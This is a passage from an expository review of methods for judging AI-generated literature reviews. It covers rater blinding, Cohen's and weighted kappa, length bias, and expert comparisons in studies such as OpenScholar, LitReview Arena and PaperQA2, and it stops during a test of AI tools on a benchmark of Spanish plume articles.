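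Extra raters also can't make up for a small number of topics. If two equally good systems are compared ten times with no ties allowed, the first will still win eight or more comparisons in about one of every 18 studies. The specialists on cross-education found many faults, but all in one text. The team ran its prompt three times, discarded an incomplete result and used the first complete review. Their study therefore shows what can go wrong in a generated review but can't establish how often it happens.

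### Blinding and conflicts of interest

A rater who knows that a program wrote a review may look harder for mistakes, or forgive them, so blinded studies don't tell raters who or what wrote each text. Morrone and colleagues instead printed "AI-WRITTEN ARTICLE" on every page, although the specialists worked without seeing one another's comments. Open labelling does no harm when the aim is to collect errors, but it would be a problem in a study meant to show that generated reviews have more errors than human ones, because the specialists didn't examine a human review under the same conditions.

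Blinding seems to work for short texts. *Large Language Models in Surgery* describes a study in which experienced surgeons could not reliably distinguish ChatGPT's research abstracts from those written by surgeons and trainees. A full review contains many more clues to whether a model wrote it. Chaudhry and colleagues list stock transitions such as "several studies highlight" and unexplained changes between past and present tense. Human surveys also usually contain figures and tables, while SurveyAgent-HKA produces only text.

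Researchers can remove some of these clues by putting every review into the same template, using one citation style and leaving out the figures, but changing the style of the sentences would change the text that raters are supposed to judge. Bao and colleagues deleted all identifying information, yet one rater wrote that a generated review showed "clear signs of AI generation". Experts can also recognise a published survey they have read, which is more likely the more expert they are. A simple check is to ask raters to guess the origin of each text after they have marked it. If their guesses are no better than chance, the blinding probably worked.

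Most of these studies come from teams with an interest in the outcome. Bao and colleagues recruited the raters for their own system. Silva and colleagues chose a topic from their own field, which helped them select papers and judge the results, but they also had several independent experts assess the reviews. Chaudhry works for ResearchPal, a company that makes AI tools for researchers. The comparison between long and short context gives the company no obvious advantage, and the paper makes many criticisms of generated reviews. The commercial interest is more relevant to the thresholds, since the team chose the scale on which every review counted as good.

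Specialists can have a personal stake in the work a review covers. Morrone and colleagues criticised the generated review for using a secondary source instead of an experiment by Hortobágyi, and for relying on an uncorrected version of a paper by Manca. Both researchers co-wrote the study with Morrone. Their complaints may well be right, but specialists notice more readily when a review neglects their own work than when it neglects someone else's.

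### Cohen's kappa

If two raters often disagree, a review's rating depends heavily on who read it. The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases where they give the same rating, but some of that agreement would arise by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this.

Suppose raters A and B read 50 reviews and decide whether each covers its topic adequately:

| | B: yes | B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
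| A: yes | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| A: no | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Total | 30 | 20 | 50 |

They agree on 20 + 15 reviews out of 50, so the observed agreement is 0.70. Rater A says yes to half of the reviews and B to 60%. If their answers were unrelated, both would say yes in 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 of the cases and both would say no in 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. The agreement expected by chance is therefore 0.50. Kappa is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.70 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.40$$

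where *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. Here the raters achieved 40% of the agreement that was possible beyond chance.

Kappa can be low even when raters nearly always agree. Suppose raters A and B both say yes to 44 of the 50 reviews and both say no to one, while only A says yes to two and only B says yes to three. They agree on 90% of the reviews, but they would agree on 87% by chance, so kappa is only 0.23. This matters for generated reviews because raters often put nearly all of them in one category. In the study by Chaudhry and colleagues, 18 of the 20 reviews were rated "good" and the other two "excellent".

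SurveyReview provides an example of this effect. Two of its annotators scored the same 280 items, and the team measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that also works with more than two raters. The two disagreed more often about criticalness (29% of items) than about structure (24%). Yet alpha was higher for criticalness (0.79 versus 0.63), probably in part because its scores were more spread out, which lowered chance agreement.

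The overall alpha of 0.74 measures how well the annotators agreed when interpreting the reviewers' reports. It doesn't show that two reviewers of the same survey would agree about its quality, which is a harder test. Narrow questions produce more agreement than broad ones. Bao and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.82 when two annotators checked whether generated reviews contained 30 specific points from human surveys.

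Agreement between the human evaluators in DeepSurvey-Bench was surprisingly high. Three evaluators used a five-point scale to rate criteria as broad as critical analysis, and kappa for each pair of evaluators on each criterion was between 0.78 and 0.89. A detailed rubric may explain some of this agreement. But high agreement doesn't prove that the ratings are right, since two evaluators could agree perfectly if both rewarded any section headed "Future directions", whatever it contained.

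### Agreement on level and on order

Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement alike, so marks of 4 and 5 count as just as different as marks of 1 and 5. Weighted kappa gives larger disagreements a larger penalty:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, o_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, e_{ij}}$$

Here *o*<sub>ij</sub> is the share of reviews to which A gives mark *i* and B gives mark *j*, and *e*<sub>ij</sub> is the share expected by chance. The penalty *w*<sub>ij</sub> is usually the distance between the marks (linear weights) or its square (quadratic weights).

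The choice of agreement measure makes a large difference when one rater is stricter than the other. Suppose rater A gives four reviews marks of 2, 3, 4 and 5, and rater B gives the same reviews 1, 2, 3 and 4. They rank the reviews identically but never give the same mark, so their rank correlation is 1 and their exact agreement is 0%.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary kappa | −0.23 |
| Weighted kappa, linear | 0.33 |
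| Weighted kappa, quadratic | 0.71 |
| Correlation of the rankings | 1.00 |

All four numbers are correct, but they are useful for different purposes. For a study comparing systems, the order of the ratings matters most, and B's strictness does little harm. For an editor deciding whether a review is good enough to publish, the level of the ratings matters, and A and B could reach opposite decisions about the same text.

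Chaudhry and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.743, which they call substantial agreement, but they don't say in their methods which weights they used. Both raters marked only two of the 20 reviews, giving 30 pairs of marks across the 15 criteria. Only one rater marked each of the other 18. The comparison between long and short context is still fair, because the same person marked both versions of each topic, but a difference between topics could reflect a difference between raters.

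Raters can bring their marks closer together by scoring a few practice reviews and discussing the results before the study starts. Chaudhry's raters discussed their disagreements after marking, which helped them clarify the criteria. Marks given after such a discussion are no longer independent, so researchers should calculate kappa from the marks given before it.

### Length, fluency and hidden errors

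A longer review has more room for key points and references, so it can score higher on coverage without being better written or argued. Length influenced experts' preferences in tests of OpenScholar, a system that answers questions using research papers. Researchers can limit the length, compare reviews of similar length or report word counts with the ratings.

These controls can cause new problems. Chaudhry and colleagues used three rounds of writing in the short-context version to make its reviews as long as those from the long-context version. One of the resulting reviews repeats its opening sentence, perhaps because the model started again in a later round, but it still scored 59. The team continued to describe the long-context reviews as longer, so the extra rounds may not have removed the difference.

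Fluency is harder to control because good writing is part of a good review, but it can also influence marks for other qualities. A confident paragraph with a reference after every sentence looks well supported, and a rater in a hurry has little reason to open the references. A separate mark for readability lets raters credit good prose, but the prose may still affect how they judge the content.

Some errors are hard for anyone outside the field to spot. In the review of cross-education, the specialists found percentages for strength gains with no indication of whether they applied to arms or legs. The discussion of the V-wave, an electrical measure of the nervous system's drive to a muscle, relied mostly on studies unrelated to cross-education. Other passages presented little-studied effects as established mechanisms. Checking that the references exist would not have revealed any of these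 errors, and most readers with a general background in physiology would have missed them too.

The four specialists didn't all find the same faults. One considered the abstract's content correct, while another objected that it presented underexplored findings as settled knowledge. One didn't comment on the review's stated aims, while another called the lack of specific research questions a critical failure. The study would have lost most of this information if it had reported only an average mark from each expert.

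## Expert comparisons of generated and human-written reviews

Two large studies in which experts compared generated and human text reached opposite results. One tested OpenScholar, a system that answers research questions with citations. Experts preferred its answers to those of human researchers up to 70% of the time. In the other study, LitReview Arena, experts compared drafts of literature reviews and preferred the human draft in 77% of the comparisons where they chose a winner. The studies differ in the length of the texts, the human work used for comparison and the qualities that experts judged.

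### How OpenScholar writes an answer

Asai, He and colleagues (2024), in *OpenScholar*, first described the system in a preprint, and *Nature* published the study in February 2026. OpenScholar searches 45 million open-access papers, which the team split into 234 million passages. It answers a question in five steps:

1. It collects 100 passages by comparing embeddings, then adds papers from a keyword search of Semantic Scholar and a web search of academic sites.
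2. A second model reads the question together with each passage and scores the passage's relevance. The system adjusts the scores for citation counts and keeps at most three passages per paper.
3. The language model drafts an answer from the ten best passages.
4. The same model writes up to three comments on its draft. If a comment points out missing content, the model also writes a new search query.
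5. The model revises the answer for each comment in turn, then looks for claims that need a citation and adds any that are missing.

Asai and colleagues call the last two steps self-feedback. In their ablations, self-feedback mattered less than re-ranking. With GPT-4o, the correctness score on computer-science questions fell from 57.7 to 52.4 out of 100 without re-ranking, and to 55.1 without self-feedback. With a much smaller model, removing self-feedback made almost no difference. When the team used the same process to produce training data, a language model judged the first draft better than the final one about 20% of the time, because revision had over-edited the text or made it repetitive.

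OpenScholar uses citation counts but doesn't build a citation network. It sometimes misses the most representative papers on a question, and Asai and colleagues suggest that citation networks could help with this.

The team tested two versions of OpenScholar, one using the May 2024 release of GPT-4o and the other using a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) that the team had trained further on scientific material. Although the *Nature* article is recent, both models are older. Ai2 is the research institute that developed OpenScholar with the University of Washington. Its *Now in Nature* (2026) describes two later systems that build on the work: the report generator in Asta, and DR Tulu, which searches in several steps and writes longer reports.

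### Sixteen raters and 108 questions

The questions came from ScholarQABench, a benchmark that the same team built to test systems on scientific literature. Most of its 2,967 questions have no human-written answer. For 100 questions in computer science, experts listed the points a good answer should contain, and a language model scored the systems' answers against these lists. OpenScholar with GPT-4o had the highest score, 57.7 out of 100.

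The comparison with humans used a different set of 108 questions in computer science, physics and biomedicine. Twelve doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers wrote answers, spending an average of 56 minutes on each. They could use search engines but not language models.

Sixteen experts then compared the generated answers with the human ones, with one to three experts judging each pair. Twelve of them had also written answers, but nobody rated answers to their own questions. Agreement between the experts was 0.68.

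| System | Preferred to human answer | Tie | Human answer preferred | Wins without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 32% | 14% | 54% | 37% |
| OpenScholar, 8-billion model | 51% | 12% | 37% | 58% |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 70% | 7% | 23% | 75% |

The figure of 51% looks like an even result, but because of the ties, the small model won considerably more often than it lost.

OpenScholar's search seems to have contributed more than fluent writing to the success of the GPT-4o version of OpenScholar. GPT-4o alone was just as fluent and received the highest mark of the three systems for organisation, 4.6 out of 5, but it still lost most of its comparisons. Its answers covered less than the human ones, while both versions of OpenScholar covered more.

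Experts also recorded whether they found each answer useful. The published differences imply that they found 84% of the human answers useful when the alternative was GPT-4o alone, 63% when it was the small OpenScholar model and 58% when it was OpenScholar with GPT-4o. The human answers were the same each time. Differences between raters may explain some of the change, but a human answer probably also seems less complete beside a fuller one. These ratings therefore don't measure how useful the human answers would be on their own.

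The experts spent about five minutes on each comparison, which is too little time to open many of the cited papers. Asai and colleagues acknowledge that raters may have paid more attention to overall writing quality than to whether the facts and citations were correct. The 70% figure is good evidence that experts liked the answers, but much weaker evidence that the answers were accurate.

### How much length explains

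The generated answers were longer than the human ones. According to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* (2026), the averages in the *Nature* article were 1,447 and 706 words for the two versions of OpenScholar and 424 for the human answers. The generated answers were therefore 3.4 and 1.7 times as long as the human ones, whereas the preprint gives ratios of 2.4 and 2.0.

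Experts valued the extra material. The team analysed 59 of the experts' written explanations for their choices. Coverage was a deciding factor in 29% of them, relevance in 23%, organisation in 12% and citations in 9%.

To separate length from quality, the team had GPT-4o condense the larger OpenScholar version's answers to 50 of the questions. The condensed answers averaged 333 words, shorter than the human average in the *Nature* article. Experts preferred them to the human answers, or called a tie, in 75% of cases, compared with 77% for the full answers.

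This is fairly strong evidence that experts weren't simply rewarding length. But the 75% combines wins and ties. If ties were as rare as before, the condensed answers won about 68% of the comparisons, but if a quarter were ties, they won only half. With 50 questions, the 75% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

The condensed answers also kept an advantage from their longer originals, because GPT-4o could select the best material from a text two or three times the length. A human writer who cut a 1,000-word draft to 333 words might also produce a better answer. It would also have helped to test human writers with more time and space. They might have done better, since experts often commented that both the condensed answers and the human ones needed more detail.

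The team ran this test only on the GPT-4o version. The small model had a narrower lead, and its answers scored below the human ones for organisation and relevance. It did better on coverage, which benefits most from extra length, so length may explain more of its 51% than of the larger version's 70%.

None of these texts was a full literature review. An answer of 424 words is about a page long, a small fraction of the length of a SurveyG review. The Times Higher Education headline nevertheless refers to "literature reviews". The article also wrongly describes ScholarQABench as a second system and attributes to it the 70% result of OpenScholar with GPT-4o. A Nature Asia (2026) press release reports the researchers' more cautious view that systems based on language models cannot fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature.

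### Complete drafts of reviews

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LitReview Arena*, set a task closer to writing a review. They asked each system to conduct a literature review on a topic taken from a survey paper on artificial intelligence, using survey papers published between 2022 and 2025 with more than 50 citations each.

The team recruited 105 people with experience writing AI papers and matched them to topics they knew. The raters read two anonymous drafts side by side, in random order, and could look up the cited papers. The team told them not to reward fluent prose, long reference lists or generic suggestions for future work. They chose the better draft on coverage, support for claims, structure, suggestions for research, and overall usefulness as a starting point. They could also call a tie or reject both drafts.

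The study produced about 3,000 judgments. Experts rated the generated draft more useful overall than the human draft in 208 of 904 decisive comparisons, or 23%. The systems included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and several "deep research" agents, which search and write in many steps. These models date from 2025 and are newer than OpenScholar's.

Zhao and colleagues converted the results into Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare strength. In the standard formula, the chance that a system with rating *R*<sub>s</sub> beats a human draft with rating *R*<sub>h</sub> is

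$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_h - R_s)/400}}$$

With equal ratings the chance is 50%, and with a deficit of 400 points it is about 9%. GPT-5.2 had the best overall rating of any system in the main test. Its ratings imply the following chances against a human draft:

| Criterion | Human drafts | GPT-5.2 | Chance that GPT-5.2 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for claims | 1,566 | 1,537 | 46% |
| Coverage | 1,787 | 1,633 | 29% |
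| Structure | 1,503 | 1,322 | 26% |
| Overall usefulness | 1,669 | 1,449 | 22% |
| Suggestions for research | 1,522 | 1,273 | 19% |

GPT-5.2's drafts nearly matched human drafts on support for claims and were furthest behind on suggestions for research. Two experts who judged the same pair of drafts agreed only 56% of the time on support for claims, so the near-tie is uncertain. They agreed 86% of the time on overall usefulness, so the main result doesn't depend much on which expert read the drafts.

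The ratings and the 23% are hard to reconcile. By the same formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro would beat a human draft less than once in 1,000 matches, and the average chance of beating one across all nine systems would be about 5%. Either the human drafts mostly faced the strongest systems, or the differences between the ratings are too large.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that usefulness depends more on structure and research suggestions than on coverage, because overall usefulness had a correlation of 0.99 with structure, 0.96 with research suggestions and 0.90 with coverage. However, these correlations compare rankings of only ten entries, the nine systems and the human drafts. The top four are the same for coverage, structure and overall usefulness, so the difference between 0.90 and 0.99 comes from a few differences in rank lower down. The study also includes a counterexample, in which an expert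 compared two drafts on how to measure accuracy in medical image analysis. The expert thought one had the clearer structure but preferred the other overall because it was broader and explained the clinical risks.

The largest weakness of the comparison is that Zhao and colleagues don't state who wrote the human drafts or how long they were. If the drafts were the published surveys that supplied the topics, the systems were being compared with some of the most cited work in the field, which raters may have recognised. The human drafts may also have been much longer than the generated ones, which would have favoured the humans, as length may have favoured OpenScholar in the other study.

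Systems designed for research reports and surveys did better than general models. Based on ratings for a subset of the topics, Open Deep Research, a freely available agent, had an estimated 39% chance of beating a human draft, and SurveyForge had a 35% chance. Open Deep Research scored nearly as well as the human drafts on structure. The general finding that models organise a field badly may therefore not apply to every system, although the ratings from this subset can't be compared directly with the main ones.

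The team also ran a small trial in biology. Human drafts came first there too, and their lead over the agents was again largest on structure and research suggestions. This makes it less likely that the result is specific to AI research.

### Who graded the propane reviews

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Automated literature research and review-generation method based on large language models*, report that their generated reviews "match or exceed manual quality". Their main example is a review of catalysts for propane dehydrogenation, which makes propylene by removing hydrogen from propane. The system answered 35 questions about each of 343 papers, repeated this five times and combined the answers. It then wrote several versions of each paragraph and used a language model to choose the best.

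No expert compared this review with a human-written one for quality. The claim comes from a separate test in which language models did all the grading. Wu and colleagues used models as graders partly because they thought human raters might be biased against a language model's recognisable style.

In one test, researchers divided 14 published reviews into 89 fragments and had three models write new text on the same topics, using the papers that the original authors had cited. The human authors had therefore already found and selected the literature. Language models compared the new text with the original on 27 points, and the researchers converted the comparisons into scores.

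| Model | Average score relative to human text | Best of nine attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, 7 billion parameters | 44% | 89% |
| Qwen2, 72 billion parameters | 65% | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 124% | 131% |

Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, scored higher than the human text. It appears to have graded its own work, since the team describes having models score themselves and used a different grader only for the smallest model, whose grades were unreliable. Statistical tests showed that the other two models graded consistently, but a model that consistently gave its own style higher grades would also pass these tests.

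Researchers in the field checked the review's accuracy by tracing its citations, and confirmed that the text matched the cited papers. A third-year doctoral student who specialises in the subject also checked the system's answers to all 35 questions for each of 25 papers, 875 answers in total, and found no invented content. But the published rates imply that only 87 of those answers were to questions the papers addressed. The system extracted all the relevant material for 50 of the 87 and missed some or all of it for the other 37. Checking for false statements doesn't measure how much these omissions weaken the review.

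Wu and colleagues also state with 95% confidence that the risk of invented content is below 0.5%. They calculated that limit from the 788 cases in which the paper did not address the question and the system correctly reported nothing. For the 50 cases in which the system extracted something, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 7%.

The expert evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the abstract makes. The system seldom invented findings, and its review had a normal length and number of citations. No one has tested whether chemists would find the review as useful as a published one.

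### Single statements against Wikipedia

An older study had experts grade one statement at a time. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) tested PaperQA2, an agent from the research organisation FutureHouse. PaperQA2 can search for papers, summarise the relevant passages, follow citations to earlier and later work, and search again if it finds too little.

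In a separate test of 248 multiple-choice questions, each with an answer in the body of a particular paper, PaperQA2 found significantly fewer of the correct papers when it couldn't follow citations. The effect on the number of correct answers was less certain. With all its tools, PaperQA2 answered 66% of the questions correctly, close to the 68% scored by the nine human participants. Of the questions it chose to answer, it got 85% right, compared with 74% for the humans. This higher precision is one reason the paper's title uses the word "superhuman".

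PaperQA2 generated 240 articles about human genes that already had substantial Wikipedia articles. Experts then graded a mix of 375 statements from the generated and Wikipedia articles without knowing the source of each.

| Experts' verdict | PaperQA2 | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Cited but unsupported | 13.5% | 24.9% |
| No citation | 3.5% | 13.6% |

Some unsupported statements were true but had the wrong citation. When the team sorted the errors by cause, they found 12 reasoning errors in the PaperQA2 statements and 26 in Wikipedia's. They also found 10 misplaced citations in the PaperQA2 statements and 16 in Wikipedia's, a smaller difference that could have been due to chance.

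The generated articles were longer than Wikipedia's, at about 1,200 words compared with 900, but this matters less here because experts judged single statements. Judging single statements can't show whether an article is well organised or leaves out something important. Wikipedia is also an easier standard than a review by specialists, because volunteers add sentences to its articles at different times and a citation can end up beside a claim it never supported. The results show that a system built on 2024 models could write better-supported gene articles than Wikipedia's, which is much easier than outperforming a good review.

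### Comparing speed

PaperQA2 took about eight minutes and cost $4.48 per article. Developers and journalists often emphasise such savings. Times Higher Education's *AI could speed up literature reviews from 'weeks to hours'* (2026) describes a paper in which academics at the University of Oxford and Imperial College London claim that AI could make literature reviews nearly 20 times faster, but that people will still have to check the reviews' scientific accuracy.

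A reported speedup overstates the time saved if it leaves out the time spent checking the generated review. Suppose a review takes a researcher 40 hours and a system reduces this to two, making the process 20 times faster. If the researcher then needs six hours to check the references and claims, the process takes eight hours and is only five times faster. A speed comparison also needs evidence that the two reviews are equally good, since a researcher could finish sooner by reading fewer papers.

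### Why the results differ

| Study | Text that raters compared | Human standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asai and colleagues | Answers of a few hundred words or more | About an hour's work by a young researcher | OpenScholar preferred in 51% or 70% of cases |
| Zhao and colleagues | Drafts of reviews | Human drafts of unstated origin | Generated drafts won 23% of decisive matches |
| Wu and colleagues | Passages on the same topic | Published reviews | One of three models ahead, according to language models |
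| Skarlinski and colleagues | Single statements | Wikipedia | Fewer unsupported statements in generated articles |

The favourable results are more likely due to the task than to newer models, because the systems in LitReview Arena were newer than OpenScholar and did worse against humans. Ten well-chosen passages may contain nearly everything needed to answer how much a row of street trees cools the air at noon. A review of street trees and urban heat also requires deciding which topics to include, whether to group studies by method or by climate, and which disagreements matter. A system that is good at finding passages therefore has a much larger advantage in answering the question than in writing the review.

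The results also depend on which human-written text is used for comparison. Experts rated OpenScholar with GPT-4o nearly a full point higher for coverage than the human answers, on a five-point scale, but in LitReview Arena humans were well ahead on coverage. A researcher can read only a few papers in an hour, so a program that searches 45 million can easily find something they missed. Someone writing a long survey may have spent months collecting papers and years working in the field. A claim that a system is "better than a human expert" can refer to either comparison, although matching the long survey is far more demanding.

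The choice of criterion can also change the result. Generated text does best when experts judge whether individual claims are supported. PaperQA2 beat Wikipedia on this criterion, and GPT-5.2 came closest to human drafts on it. Human authors do better when experts judge how well a review connects studies or identifies what researchers should do next. Studies without a direct human comparison suggest the same pattern. Chaudhry and colleagues gave their generated reviews good marks but found many of them descriptive, with longer reviews mentioning more papers without evaluating them. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (McGuire, 2026), two experts who graded blind found the generated syntheses largely accurate but short on insight.

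None of the systems in the table organises its text around a citation network. PaperQA2 follows citations only to find papers. The closest comparison with complete human reviews is still the small test of SurveyAgent-HKA, in which the human surveys did better.

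## A test against a known set of 102 articles

Most comparisons of generated reviews with human text had no complete list of the relevant literature, so raters could say that coverage seemed thin but couldn't count what was missing. Al Kalbani, McGuire and colleagues, whose two blinded experts found generated syntheses accurate but short on insight, tested six AI tools on a subject for which human researchers had already collected and classified the literature, article by article. They could therefore count omissions and also test how well the tools found and read the articles before writing.

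### The benchmark

The subject is the Spanish plume, a weather pattern associated with severe thunderstorms in western Europe. *Spanish Plume Literature Review and Case Studies* (Schultz, Lowe and Herrerias Azcue, 2024) describes a layer of hot, dry air that lies above a warm layer near the ground and acts as a lid on it. Meteorologists use the term inconsistently, in some articles for the dry air aloft, its original meaning, and in others for the humid air below. Many articles also state without evidence that the air comes from Spain, Africa or both. A tool that only repeats what the articles say will repeat the inconsistent usage and the unsupported claims.

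For a review published in 2025, Schultz and two other colleagues searched Google Scholar, Web of Science and the journals of the American and Royal Meteorological Societies for the exact phrase "Spanish plume". They kept 102 peer-reviewed articles from 1968 to 2023. Of these, 84 mention the plume only in passing, 14 use it as an integral part of their argument and four are specifically about it. Al Kalbani and colleagues call the 18 articles in the last two groups substantial.

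The exact phrase gives a clearer test of relevance than the reference lists that earlier search experiments used as the correct answer, because an article either contains the phrase or doesn't. Schultz's team may have overlooked some articles, but a tool that leaves out any of the 102 has certainly missed something. But most of the 102 matter little to someone writing about Spanish plumes, so the count of substantial articles is more useful.

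### Searching with and without a library login

Five of the tools searched for the articles in July and August 2026, using the same prompt. Three were online assistants in their "deep research" modes, which plan and run many web searches before writing a report. The other two, Codex and Claude Code, were coding agents, which run on the user's computer and can operate its browser. The prompt named the four sources that Schultz's team had searched and required evidence that each article contained the phrase.

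| Tool | Model | Articles reported | Benchmark articles named | Share of the 102 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | 42 | 41% |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | GPT-5.6 Sol | 40 | 40 | 39% |
| Gemini Deep Research | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35 | 16 | 16% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 15 | 15% |
| Claude, web interface | Claude Opus 5 | 7 | 7 | 7% |

Together the five tools found 57 of the articles. Gemini reported another 19 without naming them, so the true total could be as high as 76. Individual tools found between 4 and 12 of the 18 substantial articles. The four tools other than Gemini reported only articles that were in the benchmark, although two of the five search reports contained wrong titles for real articles. The prompt presumably limited the search to the benchmark's years, because a search in 2026 would otherwise probably turn up articles from 2024 or later.

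The team then ran each coding agent twice with the same prompt, once with the browser's cookies cleared and once after Al Kalbani had logged in to the University of Manchester's subscriptions. Codex's total rose from 42 articles to 82, and Claude Code's from 15 to 79. The login therefore reduced Codex's lead from 27 articles to three. This suggests that a comparison of search tools on the open web may mainly measure which websites the tools can access.

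Journals on the publisher Wiley's platform supplied 32 of the 40 articles that Codex gained and 41 of the 64 that Claude Code gained. Besides subscriptions, blocks on automated requests limited what the agents could find. Articles in American Meteorological Society journals are free to read after a year, but the society's website blocked Claude Code's requests, and the agent found none of the 11 articles there. Codex could access the site and found eight. Google Scholar also interrupted both agents. Logging in both gave the agents access to subscriptions and got them past some of these blocks, so the test can't separate the two effects. Each agent also ran only once per condition, though gains of 40 and 64 articles are probably too large to be chance.

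Having access to an article doesn't help a tool find it if the search engine hasn't indexed the words being searched for. A search for "Spanish plume" returned 11 results in Web of Science, which covers only titles, abstracts and keywords, and 183 in Google Scholar, which covers full texts. For articles in the journal *Weather* from before about 2005, Wiley's site shows the bibliographic details and the reference list, but the body of the article only as a scanned image. The five tools found two of these 11 *Weather* articles, compared with seven of the 11 articles from the same years in other journals. Since the reference lists are readable, a system that follows citations might have reached articles that a phrase search couldn't, but the study didn't test such a system, so this is a guess.

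### The "missing middle"

In *AI Is Ruining Scholarship* (2026), an opinion essay in the Chronicle of Higher Education, Mya Poe of Northeastern University and Dylan Dryer of the University of Maine argue that AI-written reviews cite a few foundational works, often from the 1980s and early 1990s, and a cluster of papers from 2023 onwards, with little in between. They call this gap the "missing middle" and blame it on publishers' paywalls, which limit access to papers. According to Academica's summary of the essay, *Gen AI's production of "missing-middle" literature reviews harms research*, they conclude that such a review can't show enough understanding of how the field developed to inform new research.

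Only a literature of known extent can test this claim. The five searches without a controlled login produced these results:

| Year of publication | Articles in the benchmark | Found by at least one tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1995 | 4 | 2 (50%) |
| 1995–2019 | 71 | 34 (48%) |
| 2020–2023 | 27 | 21 (78%) |

The tools clearly did better on recent work. It is harder to tell whether they also favoured old classics, because the benchmark has only four articles from before 1995. They found two of the four, the 1968 paper that first described the mechanism and the 1986 paper that popularised the name. Poe and Dryer would predict this, but two papers are little evidence.

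The login test partly supports the paywall explanation. With library access, Codex found 72% of the articles from before 2000 and 74% of those from 2020 onwards, so its bias towards recent work almost disappeared. Claude Code, with the same access, still found only 39% of the older articles but 93% of the newer ones, a gap that paywalls can't explain.

A similar gap can appear even without paywalls. In the later writing task, three tools had the full text of every article, yet NotebookLM still cited the oldest and newest articles more often than those in between. Claude Code cited a larger share of the articles the more recent they were, while Codex tended to cite older ones.

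Studies of other models have had mixed results. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of ten models, between 77% and 92% of the references confirmed as real were open access, compared with roughly 50% to 55% of published research, which fits the paywall explanation. The models also favoured highly cited papers. The median confirmed reference had between 359 and 1,132 citations, depending on the model, compared with medians of 50 to 100 for the fields. But *Citing Less Critically* (2026) found that several models cited older papers than human authors did. For five of the six models, the gap was widest, at about 1.5 to 3 years, in citations that contrasted one work with another. Language models therefore don't always favour new work, and the bias towards recent papers in the Spanish plume searches may come more from how the tools search than from the models themselves.

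### Reading all 102 articles

For the remaining tasks, the team supplied all 102 articles as PDFs, so access to the articles no longer mattered. The team tested Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM, a Google product that answers from documents the user uploads. Each tool had to build a database with one row per article and 17 columns, including how the article used the term, what evidence it gave for the air's origin and a supporting quotation with its page number. The tools had no web access and could not see the benchmark. The team could score only the four columns that the benchmark database also contains, and counted every difference from it as the tool's error.

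| | Codex | NotebookLM | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial articles recognised, of 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Passing mentions wrongly classed as substantial, of 84 | 66 (79%) | 65 (77%) | 34 (40%) |
| Cohen's kappa with the benchmark | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| Quotations given | 100 | 101 | 101 |
| Quotations that matched word for word | 100 | 94 | 101 |

A tool could recognise all 18 substantial articles by calling every article substantial. Codex came close to doing this. It classed 84 of the 102 articles as substantial, and 21% of those were, compared with 18% if it had classed them all that way. Claude Code did distinguish substantial articles from passing mentions, but about two thirds of the articles it classed as substantial were passing mentions. A review built on such judgments would greatly exaggerate how much research there is on the topic.

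Other fields had both false positives and misses. The benchmark records a prefrontal trough (an area of low pressure ahead of a cold front) in seven articles. NotebookLM identified six of the seven but also reported troughs in 33 articles where the benchmark has none. Codex made no false reports but missed six of the seven. The tools agreed with the benchmark for 64% to 75% of articles on whether "Spanish plume" referred to the stream of air or the wider weather pattern.

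The team wrote a script that searched for each quotation on the page the tool had named and then in the whole article, ignoring differences in spacing, hyphens and line numbers. All of Codex's quotations were on the page it gave, as were 98 of Claude Code's 101. NotebookLM altered the wording of seven quotations without marking the change. Of its 94 exact quotations, only 42 were on the page it gave, even though the script accepted either the PDF page number or the printed one.

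Codex's quotations were therefore exact, but it misjudged most of the articles they came from. An exact quotation shows that the tool has the right text, but not that it has understood the text's role in the article. The database format is still more practical because a script can check a hundred quotations at once, whereas someone has to find each quotation in a written review by hand. For this reason, Al Kalbani and colleagues suggest asking for a database along with the review.

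### What the two experts thought of the writing

The same three tools then wrote a critical synthesis of the 102 articles, covering ten themes, including the history of the term, the origin of the air, areas of agreement and research gaps. The prompt required a source and page for every claim and prohibited outside knowledge. Where the articles gave too little evidence, the tools had to write "Not established by the provided sources."

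Al Kalbani removed the tools' names and gave all three texts the same citation format. Two co-authors of the study then scored them independently. David Schultz had led the benchmark review. Alexandra Anderson-Frey, an expert on severe storms, had taken no part in it. Each scored every theme from 1 to 5 on five criteria, which makes 50 ratings per text per expert and 300 in total. The means were:

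| Expert | Tool | Writing | Depth | Veracity | Insight | Usefulness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schultz | Claude Code | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.32 |
| Schultz | NotebookLM | 4.2 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 3.68 |
| Schultz | Codex | 3.6 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.34 |
| Anderson-Frey | Codex | 3.1 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.92 |
| Anderson-Frey | Claude Code | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.82 |
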